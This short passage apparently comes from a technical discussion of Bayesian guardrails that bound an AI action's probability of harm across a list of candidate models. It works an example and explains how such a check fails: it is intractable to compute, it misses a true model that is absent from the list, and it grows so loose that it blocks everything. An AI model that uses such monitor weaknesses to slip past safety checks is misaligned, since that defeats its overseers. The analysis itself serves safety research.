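Suppose the largest product comes from a model with a probability of 0.001 that predicts a 10% chance of harm. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0001 / 0.0005, or 20%. The highest prediction among all models with a probability of at least 0.0005 is also a valid limit.

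No computer can carry out these calculations exactly for a rich list of models, and an ensemble of trained networks is a very small sample of such a list. It is also hard to ensure that the list includes the true model. If every model on it treats the unknown obstacle on input C as clear road, so does the least favourable one. A longer list is more likely to include the true model but divides the initial probability among more models. If the true model starts at one in a million, the limit in the example becomes 2,000 instead of 0.20. Since no probability can exceed 1, a check based on that limit would block the action whether it was dangerous or not.
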